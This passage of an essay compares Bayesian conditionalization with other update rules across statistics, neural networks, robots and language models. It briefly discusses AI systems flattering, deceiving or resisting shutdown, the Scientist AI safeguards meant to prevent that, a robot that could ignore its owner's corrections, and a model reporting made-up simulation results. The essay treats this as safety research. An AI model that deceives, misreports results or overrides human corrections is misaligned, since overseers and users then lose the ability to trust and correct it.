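(average over q of −log P(data | H)) + (distance of q from the prior)

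The first quantity is large if q favours hypotheses that fit the data badly. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Conditionalization gives the credences that minimize the sum, whether or not any of the hypotheses is true. Multiplying the first quantity by η gives tempered updating, and replacing it with a different penalty gives generalized Bayesian updating.

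For example, a robot takes five temperature readings of 19, 20, 20, 21 and 100 degrees. In its model, readings vary around the true temperature in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and its prior is almost flat. After conditionalizing, the robot is nearly certain that the temperature is close to 36, the average of the readings. Tempering with a power of 0.1 widens its uncertainty from about 0.4 degrees to 1.4 but leaves the estimate at 36. If the robot instead penalizes each possible temperature by its absolute distance from the readings, its credences peak at 20.

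The designer then has to choose a multiplier that sets how strongly the new penalty counts. Doubling the penalty wouldn't change the best estimate, but it would make the robot more confident. Jewson describes several ways to choose the multiplier. Many try to match the robot's stated uncertainty to how much its estimates would vary in repeated samples. A single multiplier generally can't do this for every unknown quantity at once.

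The traditional Bayesian solution is to keep conditionalizing but use a model in which extreme readings are less surprising. A designer who expects faulty sensors can do this, and has to change something because more readings won't fix the model. Jewson notes that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, while the effect of a misspecified likelihood generally does not.

### Neural networks that counted their evidence too often

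A 2020 study of neural networks seemed to show the opposite of Grünwald and van Ommen's result, since the networks did better when their updates gave the evidence extra weight.

A neural network calculates its answers using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network treats every setting as a hypothesis, uses the training data to update the probability of each, and averages their predictions, weighted by the updated probabilities (the posterior). Exact calculation is impossible for networks of a useful size, so researchers sample settings from an approximation to the posterior.

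*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) tests raising the whole posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a "temperature". Conditionalization is the case T = 1. A temperature of 1/10 is roughly like showing the network ten copies of every training example, although it also sharpens the prior. Researchers call a posterior with T below 1 a cold posterior.

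One network classified small photographs into ten categories, and another classified film reviews as positive or negative. On the photographs, temperatures below 1/10 gave clearly better accuracy and Brier scores, and even T = 1/10,000 beat T = 1. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. At T = 1, both Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

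Other researchers had used cold posteriors (T < 1) for years, sometimes by accident. Wenzel and colleagues traced the temperature in one earlier paper to a programming mistake, and they knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1, the setting that corresponds to standard Bayesian updating.

"How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?" tested whether its sampling method was at fault by comparing it with a slower, more reliable one on small networks, using artificial data generated from the network's own prior. The two methods agreed closely, and both performed best at T = 1, the setting that gives the standard Bayesian posterior, as theory predicts for such data. The poor performance at T = 1 on real data therefore probably came from the prior or the likelihood.

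The prior did look bad. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights at random from it and found that a typical draw put almost all the photographs into the same few categories, which nobody who had seen the photographs would have expected. But making the prior wider or narrower didn't remove the effect, and among simple networks, the effect was stronger in larger ones.

### Explanations for cold posteriors

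In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) proposed that the networks' priors overestimate how often the labels are wrong. Well-known collections of test images have unusually reliable labels because people have checked them. A model that assumes noisier labels learns too little from each one.

Suppose a network assumes that labels for cats and dogs are right 80% of the time. A single "cat" label then favours cat by 4 to 1. If labels are really right 99.9% of the time, it should favour cat by 999 to 1. Counting the label five times, as a temperature of 1/5 does, gives 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, which is close to correct. A network with that temperature would therefore nearly match a Bayesian who knew how reliable the labels were.

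This also explains why tempering can help both when it increases the weight of the evidence and when it reduces it. The reasoner in the regression example gave too much weight to the evidence for complicated curves, while the network here gives too little weight to its labels. Adlam and colleagues show that in one kind of regression, updating at any temperature is equivalent to conditionalizing from a modified prior. They found no direct equivalence for classification, although cooling may still bring the network closer to what its designers believe.

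Another explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, in which researchers add altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images. This makes it unclear how many pieces of evidence the network has seen. According to *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation, and Bayesian networks can perform almost as well at T = 1 as at the best temperature. In the paper's experiments, cooling sometimes made predictions worse.

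Augmentation probably doesn't fully explain why cooling helps. Wenzel and colleagues' film-review network didn't use augmentation, but cooling still helped. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites a study in which the effect remained after the researchers built augmentation into the likelihood properly. It also reports that priors based on data seemed to reduce the effect in smaller networks and increase it in larger ones.

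*Priors Matter* (2025) tested agents that learn to play simplified Atari games by trial and error, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures. The agents performed better at lower temperatures. It may matter that they start with very little data, because the paper cites a proof that, under certain conditions, temperature doesn't affect predictions when there is a lot of data. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the benefit of lower temperatures as a reason to question both the priors and the approximation methods, and notes evidence that this benefit depends on the network's architecture.

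Cooling can also correct an approximation, as *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows for a popular method that treats a network's weights as independent. Suppose two weights each have a variance of 1, their correlation is −0.9, and the prediction is their sum. The exact variance of the prediction is 0.2, because errors in one weight mostly cancel errors in the other. The approximation ignores the correlation and gives 0.38. Cooling it to a temperature of about 0.53 brings the variance back to 0.2, so the cooled network is closer to conditionalization than the uncooled one. This can't explain Wenzel and colleagues' results, since they didn't use this approximation, but it means a low temperature alone doesn't show that an agent has departed from Bayes.

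### Robots that can't explain a correction

Robots that learn from people often have misspecified models, because people care about things the robots' designers didn't think of. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk. Its two hypotheses are that its owner wants the cup kept high and that its owner wants it kept low. The owner wants the cup kept away from their laptop, so they push the arm sideways, and it rises a little as it moves.

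The robot doesn't expect a push like this under either hypothesis. Say the push has a probability of 0.02 if the owner wants the cup high and 0.002 if they want it low. Conditionalization uses only the ratio of these probabilities, so a robot that began with equal credences becomes 91% sure that the owner wants the cup high, even though the push had nothing to do with height and the belief may be false.

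In 2020 Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed that a robot learning from a person's behavior should also estimate how well its hypotheses explain that behavior. If none of them explains it well, the robot should learn less from the behavior. They applied the method to a robot arm with seven joints, using both physical corrections and demonstrations of a task.

The coffee robot can do something similar by adding a third possibility, that the push is about something it has no hypothesis for. Suppose it gives this possibility a prior of 0.1 and assigns the push a probability of 0.1 under it, whether or not the owner wants the cup high. After the push, its credence in the third possibility rises to about 0.50, and its credence that the owner wants the cup high is 0.70 instead of 0.91. The robot still learns from corrections it has a hypothesis for. If the owner had pushed the arm straight up,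 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.01 under the original hypotheses, its credence that the owner wants the cup high would have reached 0.94, compared with 0.97 without the third possibility.

This is an improvement for a designer who knows the list of hypotheses is incomplete but doesn't know what is missing. But the coffee robot is still conditionalizing. The designer has added a crude hypothesis that covers everything they didn't think of, and has guessed how likely a push would be if that hypothesis were true.

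The robot still doesn't know about the laptop, so after discounting the push, it may carry the next cup along the same path. A robot that discounts corrections it can't explain could ignore its owner exactly when the owner knows something it doesn't. The designer would do better to have the robot stop and ask when its hypotheses fit the correction badly.

### Which results favour a different rule?

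We can sort these results by asking what it would take for conditionalization to do as well.

| Alternative | Why it did better | What conditionalization would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for explanations, single reasoner | The measure rewarded speed or frequent small wins | Nothing, if average accuracy is the goal and the prior fits the coins |
| Bonus for explanations, groups | Averaging wasted evidence | A Bayesian way to learn from other reasoners |
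| Tempered regression | The model wrongly assumed constant variation | A model in which variation depends on X |
| Cold posteriors | Disputed, but probably a poor prior or likelihood in many cases | A better prior or likelihood, which may differ between networks |
| Discounting unexplained corrections | The hypotheses left out what the person wanted | A hypothesis that covers unknown reasons |

Tempered updating has the strongest case for being better than Bayesian updating, because it can help a designer who doesn't know what is wrong with the model. In the regression tests, it reduced accuracy only slightly when the model was correct and prevented serious errors when it wasn't. A designer who thinks there is a fair chance that the robot's model is wrong could reasonably accept that loss, even though tempering would be unnecessary with a perfect model.

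## Update rules that come out of training

In most of the comparisons so far, a researcher had written the update rule as a formula. Nobody writes one for a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its engineers choose the network's structure, the training texts and a penalty for bad predictions, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the penalties are low. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network's predictions still change as its input grows. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it follows a built-in rule that even the people who trained the network can't state.

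### Why training on predictions leads towards Bayes

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why training of this kind pushes a network towards Bayesian updating, even if nobody programs Bayes' formula into it.

Take the robot's coin again. A programmer simulates 8,000 coins, of which 10% have two heads and the rest are fair, and tosses each one many times. The network sees one coin's tosses in order and gives a probability of heads before each toss, but never sees which kind of coin it is. The penalty is the logarithmic score, which machine-learning researchers call log loss. On average, the sequences divide up like this:

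| Tosses so far | Sequences that begin this way | Next toss is heads | Share | Double-headed coins among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 4,400 | 0.55 | 10% |
| One head | 4,400 | 2,600 | 0.59 | 18% |
| Two heads | 2,600 | 1,700 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Three heads | 1,700 | 1,250 | 0.74 | 47% |

The network receives the same input for all 2,600 sequences that begin with two heads, so it has to make the same prediction for each of them. If it predicts x, its average log loss on the next toss is −0.65 log x − 0.35 log(1 − x), which is lowest when x is 0.65. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards the share in the fourth column. A Bayesian who started with credence 0.1 in a double-headed coin would predict the same number. At each toss, half of the remaining fair coins land tails and drop out of the group, while all the double-headed ones stay, so the proportions in the training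 examples already match the result of conditionalizing.

The general argument has three steps. First, average the log loss over coins and sequences:

expected loss = −Σ P(sequence) × log(network's probability for the sequence)

Here P(sequence) is the sequence's overall frequency in training, averaged over all the coins. Second, log loss is strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these frequencies. Third, the probability of a sequence is the product of the predictions made at each toss, so the best prediction at each toss is

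P(next toss | tosses so far) = Σ P(coin | tosses so far) × P(next toss | coin)

The first factor in the sum is the Bayesian posterior. Greaves and Wallace's theorem rests on similar reasoning, but the weights here come from the training data instead of the agent's own prior. A designer who knows that every coin is fair can therefore pass this knowledge on to the agent by simulating only fair coins, without writing a prior or a special update rule. A mechanic's recordings of failing pumps can likewise pass on knowledge that nobody can put into words.

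Training pushes a network towards Bayesian predictions more strongly on some inputs than on others. If a network ignored its input and always predicted 0.55, its average loss after one head would be 0.680, compared with 0.677 for the best prediction. After three heads, it would be 0.651, compared with 0.578. Training also does little to correct a bad prediction for an input that rarely occurs, because the error adds almost nothing to the total loss.

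According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a network can reach the ideal predictor only if it is able to represent it and training fully converges. Ortega and colleagues also assume that the true source of the data is among those that generated the training sequences. If it is, the ideal network's total extra loss, compared with a predictor that knew the source from the start, is at most log(1/prior), however long the sequence. For the double-headed coin, this bound is log 10, or about 2.3.

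*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, where an agent has to find out which of several options pays best. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones. Their computational structure was also similar, in that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. For the coins, this would mean that the network's memory records whether a tail has appeared and, if not, how many heads have, which is all a Bayesian needs to know.

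Whether a trained agent behaves like a Bayesian depends on the training procedure, which designers can change. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises only its expected return and treats uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge like any other. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) modified the procedure to produce agents that were sensitive to risk, or that acted differently when they lacked knowledge. A designer who wants a more cautious agent can therefore train one whose actions are not Bayes-optimal.

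### A network that did better than its training prior

The ideal network for the coin task fails on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After the first tail, it will predict 0.5 for every later flip, because every training coin that landed tails was fair. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that real networks can avoid this kind of failure.

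The researchers trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on prediction problems that each had a hidden list of eight numbers. An example consisted of eight inputs and an output, which was the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus some noise. The network saw up to 16 examples per problem and had to predict the output. Each network trained on only a fixed set of hidden lists, drawn from a bell curve, and the researchers varied the size of this set.

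They compared the networks with two Bayesians. One was certain that the hidden list was among those in the training set. The other used the whole bell curve as its prior, so it made the same predictions as a standard method called ridge regression. A simpler problem with one hidden number shows the difference. Suppose the training set contains only −1 and 1, and the true number is 0.3. As examples accumulate, the first Bayesian becomes certain that the number is 1, while the second settles near 0.3.

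With up to about 64 lists in the training set, the transformer matched the first Bayesian, doing very well on familiar lists and badly on new ones. With more lists, it moved towards the second Bayesian. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, more training on the same lists made the transformer more like the first Bayesian, as the theory predicts. Above that threshold, more training unexpectedly made it more like the second, although the first has the lower training loss.

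Raventós and colleagues tested two simpler explanations. Training small networks for four times as long didn't move the threshold, so undertraining probably wasn't the cause. To test whether the network just couldn't remember so many lists precisely, they blurred the first Bayesian's prior by whatever amount worked best on new lists, but the transformer still did better. They suspect that something in the training process favours the broader solution. Adding a penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, which fits this idea.

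The word "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title could mislead. The transformer did not predict like a Bayesian whose prior was the training distribution, but it did predict much like one with a wider prior. It also learned the right wider prior when the researchers drew the lists from a distribution with a different shape. A Bayesian who regarded the training lists as a sample from some unknown larger population might have made much the same predictions.

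This is still the closest trained counterpart to Pruss's robot. The researchers knew what distribution the lists came from but never told the network, and the network was more accurate on that distribution because it departed from its training prior. But they didn't design the departure, and they couldn't have known in advance how many lists it would take.

### Predictions that drift without evidence

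It is harder to say what a Bayesian in a language model's position would predict, because nobody can write down the distribution behind its training texts. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) avoids this problem by testing the martingale condition, which applies whatever the prior is.

After seeing 15 heads in 50 coin tosses, a Bayesian who started with equal credence in every possible bias would give heads a probability of 16/52, or 0.308, on the next toss. If the Bayesian then invents the 51st toss by sampling from that prediction and treats it as real, the predicted probability of heads on the 52nd rises to 0.321 after an invented head and falls to 0.302 after an invented tail. The average, weighted by how often each result is invented, is still 0.308 because an invented toss isn't evidence. If a model's average prediction moves, the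 model has changed its forecast based on data it made up, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

The problem could matter in practice. They imagine a drug company that is halfway through a trial of 100 patients and asks a language model to predict the results for the other 50, so that it can decide whether to stop early. If the model fails the test, its forecast for a patient can depend on the order in which it predicts the missing results, even though that order should be irrelevant.

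Their tests used Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4:

- After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian while they invented 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception. When the models invented 100 tosses, failures became more common.
- With 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, followed by 50 invented ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short statements about patients' symptoms and diseases.

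Some failures on long sequences may be accumulated slips. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the shorter sequences. In the coin test, the largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, may be responsible. This would fit Ortega and colleagues' argument, which gives a reason to expect Bayesian predictions only from training that rewards accurate prediction.

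Engineers train a prior-fitted network on artificial data drawn from a prior they choose, so that it will approximate Bayesian prediction from that prior. Even these networks can depart slightly from Bayesian prediction. *Position* (2025) reports that they tended to become a little more certain over the first few invented data points, which violates the martingale condition, and then stabilised.

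*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same condition to models that reason or debate in words. It measures how well a model's prior alone predicts the direction of its update. For example, if a model's credences of 0.7 rise to 0.8 on average after it reasons about the questions, its prior is driving the change. *Martingale Score* calls this belief entrenchment.

### How newer language models update

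Many newer models can reason at length before they answer, which makes a large difference. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights. It showed them 100 tosses of coins with a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of heads and measured the probability each model gave to "heads" as its next answer. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

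The smaller models' predictions could also change noticeably when the same tosses arrived all at once instead of one at a time. Unless how the tosses arrive is evidence about the coin, these models didn't have a single update rule for coin tosses.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (October 2026) reported much better results for models that reason. In one task, a model had to identify which of eight invented classes a protein belonged to, given a prior, the exact probabilities governing each experiment, and the results so far. Five open models that answered without reasoning were all far from the correct posterior. A Bayesian that chose its own experiments ended up giving the true class over 30 percentage points more probability, on average, than each of these models did.

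Three of the models could also reason before answering, and when they did, their posteriors were almost exact. Their remaining mistakes were mostly in arithmetic. In a harder version, the posterior had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, so it sometimes reported made-up results. When the researchers let it write and run Python code, it came close to the correct posterior.

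This shows that a model can apply Bayes' formula when someone gives it the prior and the likelihoods, but it is weaker evidence about how the model updates when it has to supply them itself. In a game of twenty questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues compared each model's credences with those implied by its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. Reasoning helped here too, but even the best model was mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

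Other studies found that models update too much in some settings and too little in others. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models chose batches of experiments to optimize a chemical or biological process. All of them overreacted to new results, especially the first batch, which overwrote most of their prior beliefs. Later updates were closer to the right size. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small.

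A model's credences can also differ between conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film getting various review scores, and checked whether their answers allowed a Dutch book. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, nearly every combination of model and probability rule they tested had a violation rate above 50%. When the questions were asked in one conversation, Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and another reasoning model, Gemma, failed in one scenario out of 30. A designer who wants coherent credences over weeks of work would therefore have to store them outside the conversation, as Filbry and colleagues recommend.

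The prompt also affects how a model updates. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models departed from Bayes' rule even when told to follow it. Large models could also imitate other rules on request, including one that favours evidence forming a coherent story, much like Douven's bonus for explanations.

Agreement with Bayes' rule can also be weak evidence of careful updating. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude came close to the posteriors implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But in one of its studies, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning the model treated the evidence as impossible under one of the two hypotheses. An infinite ratio leads to certainty from almost any prior, so the test can hardly distinguish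 a careful Bayesian from a model that jumps to conclusions.

### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

One response to these failures is to train the model on a Bayesian's answers. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, first released in 2025. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), which Qiu also co-wrote, examines the resulting models.

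In each of the task's five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a user, then sees which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant must infer how much the user cares about each. A Bayesian program keeps a probability for every possible set of preferences and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. One copy of the language model Gemma 2 9B was trained on this program's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another was trained on the flights the users actually wanted.

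The copy trained on the Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time on new examples, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the true answers. The original model was close to chance (33%).

This result is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' argument, which implies that training on true outcomes should also lead to Bayesian predictions, because their argument is about fully converged training. Suppose the evidence after one round makes the first flight 60% likely to be the user's favourite, the second 30% and the third 10%. The Bayesian always recommends the first flight. The user's true favourite is a different flight in four cases out of ten, so a model trained on the true answers needs many similar cases to learn that the first is the best guess. The Bayesian's answers are therefore less noisy examples to learn from when training data is limited.

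Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the model had acquired Bayesian credences or just learned to give similar answers. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian's second choice and 17% to its last, whereas the other model gave 48% and 26%. Simple statistical probes fitted to the network's middle layers could recover credences about the user's preferences, and these were more accurate in the Bayesian-trained model. Copying that model's internal states into the other model made the other model agree with the Bayesian more often, but still less often than the Bayesian-trained model did.

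This study provides limited evidence of transfer. Agreement didn't change significantly when the researchers reordered the rounds or made one of the user's choices random, and it fell when they made three random. All these tests were about flights, so they don't show whether a model trained this way would also update better about medical symptoms.

A language model trained to copy the Bayesian program also learns the program's assumptions. If a user cares mainly about the airline, which isn't one of the four features, the program's model is misspecified, and a language model that copies it well will copy its mistakes.

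### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Another response is to build a system specifically to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

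The main reason for the proposal is safety. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, then get rewards for answers people approve of. Bengio argues that both stages can give a system goals nobody specified, which could lead it to flatter, deceive or resist shutdown. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network called the Predictor, which should estimate the probability of a statement from a fixed prior and fixed data, whatever effect its answer might have.

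They want to achieve this partly through how they represent the data. If a web page claims that a supplement cures colds, the data should record that the claim appeared on the page, along with its source and date. The Predictor then has to explain why the claim appeared. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.05 that the supplement works. It assigns probability 0.9 to such a page appearing if the supplement works and 0.6 if it doesn't, because sellers write such pages anyway. After seeing the page, its credence rises only to 0.07. Schoenfield's rule for the wet-floor sensor likewise replaces "E" with "I learned E".

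The other safeguard is consequence-invariant training, under which a prediction's effects on the world are never rewarded. Suppose a bank will fail if a trusted system forecasts its failure. If training rewarded calm markets, it would favour a network that understated the risk. Consequence-invariant training would compare the forecast only with the fixed data, so it would not reward the network for understating the risk.

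The Predictor can still be part of a system that acts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a separate program proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms. In Bengio and colleagues' design, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm from giving it is too high.

According to their safety theorem, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor under stated assumptions. The reasoning is that a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such patterns are rare among possible networks and training does not reward them. For example, if a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. Errors with a common cause would be much more likely to occur together, so the result depends heavily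 on the assumption that dangerous patterns are rare.

The theorem doesn't cover misuse, or unintentional mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior itself, so both the Predictor and the guardrail could miss a hazard if the data contain no evidence of it.

Raventós and colleagues showed that training a network for accuracy doesn't always determine which Bayesian posterior it will approximate. They trained transformers towards one posterior, but with enough variety in the data, the transformers ended up close to another, which gave better predictions on new problems.

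Since the proposal, LawZero has published mainly theory. The 2026 paper sets out what the system for labelling claims must do but doesn't give an algorithm for it. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

### Knowledge or error?

When a trained network departs from a Bayesian reference, it may have learned something from its data that the reference prior leaves out, or it may be wrong. Suppose a network sees a coin land heads seven times in ten and gives heads a probability of 0.8 on the next toss. A Bayesian who started with equal credence in every bias would give it 8/12, or 0.67. The network's answer is almost exactly right if it trained on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Otherwise, it may be overreacting to the ten tosses.

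The martingale condition can't settle whether an agent should update like a Bayesian. A network that fails the condition isn't conditionalizing from its own prior. But a robot that keeps its credence that a coin is double-headed at 0.1 after seeing it land heads isn't conditionalizing either, and a designer might have good reason to install that rule.

The designer needs outcomes from the environment where the network will be used. They could collect 1,000 coins there that have each landed heads seven times in ten, and toss each one again. If about 800 land heads, the network's prediction reflected information that the equal prior left out. If about 667 do, its update was too large. The less accurate prediction will have an average Brier penalty about 0.018 higher in either case. More generally, the designer should give the network and a conditionalizer the same evidence on new cases from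 that environment, and compare their average scores under a strictly proper scoring rule.

Two easier checks can reveal errors before any outcomes are available. One is to change something that shouldn't affect the answers, such as the order of the tosses. The other is to give the network more time to reason. If the answers then match the correct posterior, as they did in Filbry and colleagues' simpler protein task, the network was probably approximating Bayes badly.

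*BayesBench* shows why the direction of a departure from the Bayesian answer isn't enough to classify it. After 25 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayesian reference is 0.255. A small model that stays at 0.42 could have a strong prior that coins are fair, equivalent to having already seen 100 heads and 100 tails. That prior might reflect knowledge, since most real coins are fair, but it wouldn't explain why some small models answered differently when given the same tosses all at once. Nor would it explain a large model's estimate of 0.05, because a coin with a 5% chance of heads would almost never land heads 25 times in 100.

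Whether a learned update rule predicts better than a Bayesian can depend on the test cases. Raventós and colleagues compared their transformer with a Bayesian who knew the lists in the transformer's training set. The transformer predicted worse on those lists and better on new ones. A designer who tested it only on the training lists would have counted its departure from Bayes as a fault and might have trained it away.

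## Whether a robot that notices its non-Bayesian habits should remove them

A designer can collect outcomes to find out whether a built-in rule is wise or faulty, but a robot that has just noticed its own habits may have no outcomes to examine. It knows its present credences and that, if the coin lands heads, it will keep its credence in "heads and unicorns" at 0.05, although conditionalization would raise it to 0.1. It has to decide from this whether to rewrite its rule.

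By its own credences, the robot should remove its non-Bayesian habits. With a weight of 1000 on the conjunction, it expects conditionalizing to save it 2.5 points after heads and nothing after tails, an average of 1.25 points per toss. A designer who gives unicorns a 1% chance expects the same change to lose the robot 3.25 points per toss, but the robot doesn't have the designer's credences, so it can't do that calculation.

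The robot can also predict that seeing a fair coin land will, on average, halve its credence in the conjunction. That credence is 0.05 now, and it will be 0.05 after heads or 0 after tails, which averages to 0.025. This violates the martingale condition, which requires the robot's current credence to equal its expected future credence.

Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement, called Reflection. If an agent supposes that its later credence in some claim will be r, then on that supposition its credence in the claim should already be r. The robot violates Reflection because its later credence in "heads and unicorns" will be 0.05 only if the coin lands heads, but its present credence in that conjunction given heads is 0.1.

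Violating Reflection, the principle that your current credences should match those you expect to have later, isn't always a fault. Someone who expects to get drunk tonight and feel sure they can drive safely shouldn't adopt that confidence now. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla rejects Reflection as a general requirement, along with a similar one about present credences. To illustrate the problem with the second, he borrows Sherrilyn Roush's example of someone who witnesses a crime and becomes 95% confident that John did it, but knows that very confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. The witness can reasonably think that John's guilt is less than 95% likely, given that they are 95% confident of it.

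The robot's drift therefore shows that its present credences and its rule disagree, but not which is mistaken. The robot could make them agree on the conjunction by changing the rule, or it could defer to the rule and lower its present credence in unicorns, given heads, to 0.05.

### Losing money on three bets

A bookmaker can turn the disagreement into money. David Lewis devised the general method, and here it is for the unicorn robot, with stakes of $100:

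1. Before the toss, the robot pays $10 for a bet that returns $100 if the coin lands heads and unicorns exist. If the coin lands tails, the bookmaker refunds the $10. This is fair because the robot's credence in unicorns given heads is 0.1.
2. Also before the toss, it pays $2.50 for a bet that returns $5 if the coin lands heads.
3. If the coin lands heads, the bookmaker offers the robot $5 for a promise to pay $100 if "heads and unicorns" is true. The robot's credence in the conjunction is still 0.05, so it accepts.

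| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on unicorns, conditional on heads | −$10.00 | $0 |
| Side bet on heads | +$2.50 | −$2.50 |
| Promise sold after heads | +$5.00 | no deal |
| Total | −$2.50 | −$2.50 |

If unicorns turn out to exist, the robot wins $100 on the conditional bet and owes it back under the promise. It loses $2.50 whatever happens. The loss per dollar of stake is 0.025, which equals the amount its credence in the conjunction will fall on average.

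If the bookmaker instead asked for a promise to pay if "unicorns exist", the robot would charge $10, because its credence in that proposition stays at 0.1. Lewis's theorem assumes that the agent's later credences are coherent, and this robot's aren't. A robot with the rule for the double-headed coin does meet the assumption. It pays $18.18 for a bet that the coin is double-headed, conditional on heads, and sells the bet back for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it also pays $4.50 for a side bet that returns $8.18 on heads, it loses $4.50 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

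Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no bookmaker can guarantee a loss for an agent that has coherent credences and conditionalizes, given Lewis's assumptions, one of which is that the agent and the bookmaker both learn the truth. Suppose the coin lands tails, but the robot and the bookmaker both misread it as heads. When the mistake is discovered, the robot gets its $10 back and keeps the $5 for a promise it will never have to honour, so it ends up $2.50 ahead.

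Rescorla closed this gap in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022). In the unicorn case, his method would make the final deal conditional too. The bookmaker offers it whatever the two of them think they saw, and cancels it if the coin actually landed tails. The robot then loses $2.50 even if they misread the coin. Pettigrew's *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2020) derives Rescorla's version from a more general Dutch book argument.

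Rescorla argues that violating Reflection doesn't expose an agent to a sure loss in the same way. Van Fraassen's bets against violators guarantee a loss only if the bookmaker can always tell what the agent's later credence is, and people can be wrong even about their own credences. This reply is harder to defend for a robot that keeps its credences in a readable file, but the unicorn robot's problem comes from its update rule rather than its doubts about itself.

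### When the sure loss matters

Few robots meet a bookmaker like this. The bookmaker has to know beforehand which way the rule departs from conditionalization, though not exactly how far. With a smaller side bet, costing $1 and returning $2, the robot would still lose $4 overall after heads and $1 after tails. If the bookmaker had the direction wrong and the robot moved to 0.15 after heads, the robot would buy at $10 and sell at $15.

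For the Dutch book to be a criticism of its reasoning, the robot must also be able to foresee the loss. Rescorla describes someone who has credence 0.2 that Hesperus is Phosphorus and bets accordingly. Both are names for Venus, so this person loses in every possible world, but the loss isn't guaranteed from their point of view. Until the robot notices its habit, it is in a similar position, since each of the three bets looks fair and it doesn't know it will sell cheaply.

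By then, though, the robot can refuse the conditional bet, which is easier than rewriting itself, because it knows what it will do after heads. Rescorla's bookmaker needs an agent that accepts every bet it finds acceptable when considered alone.

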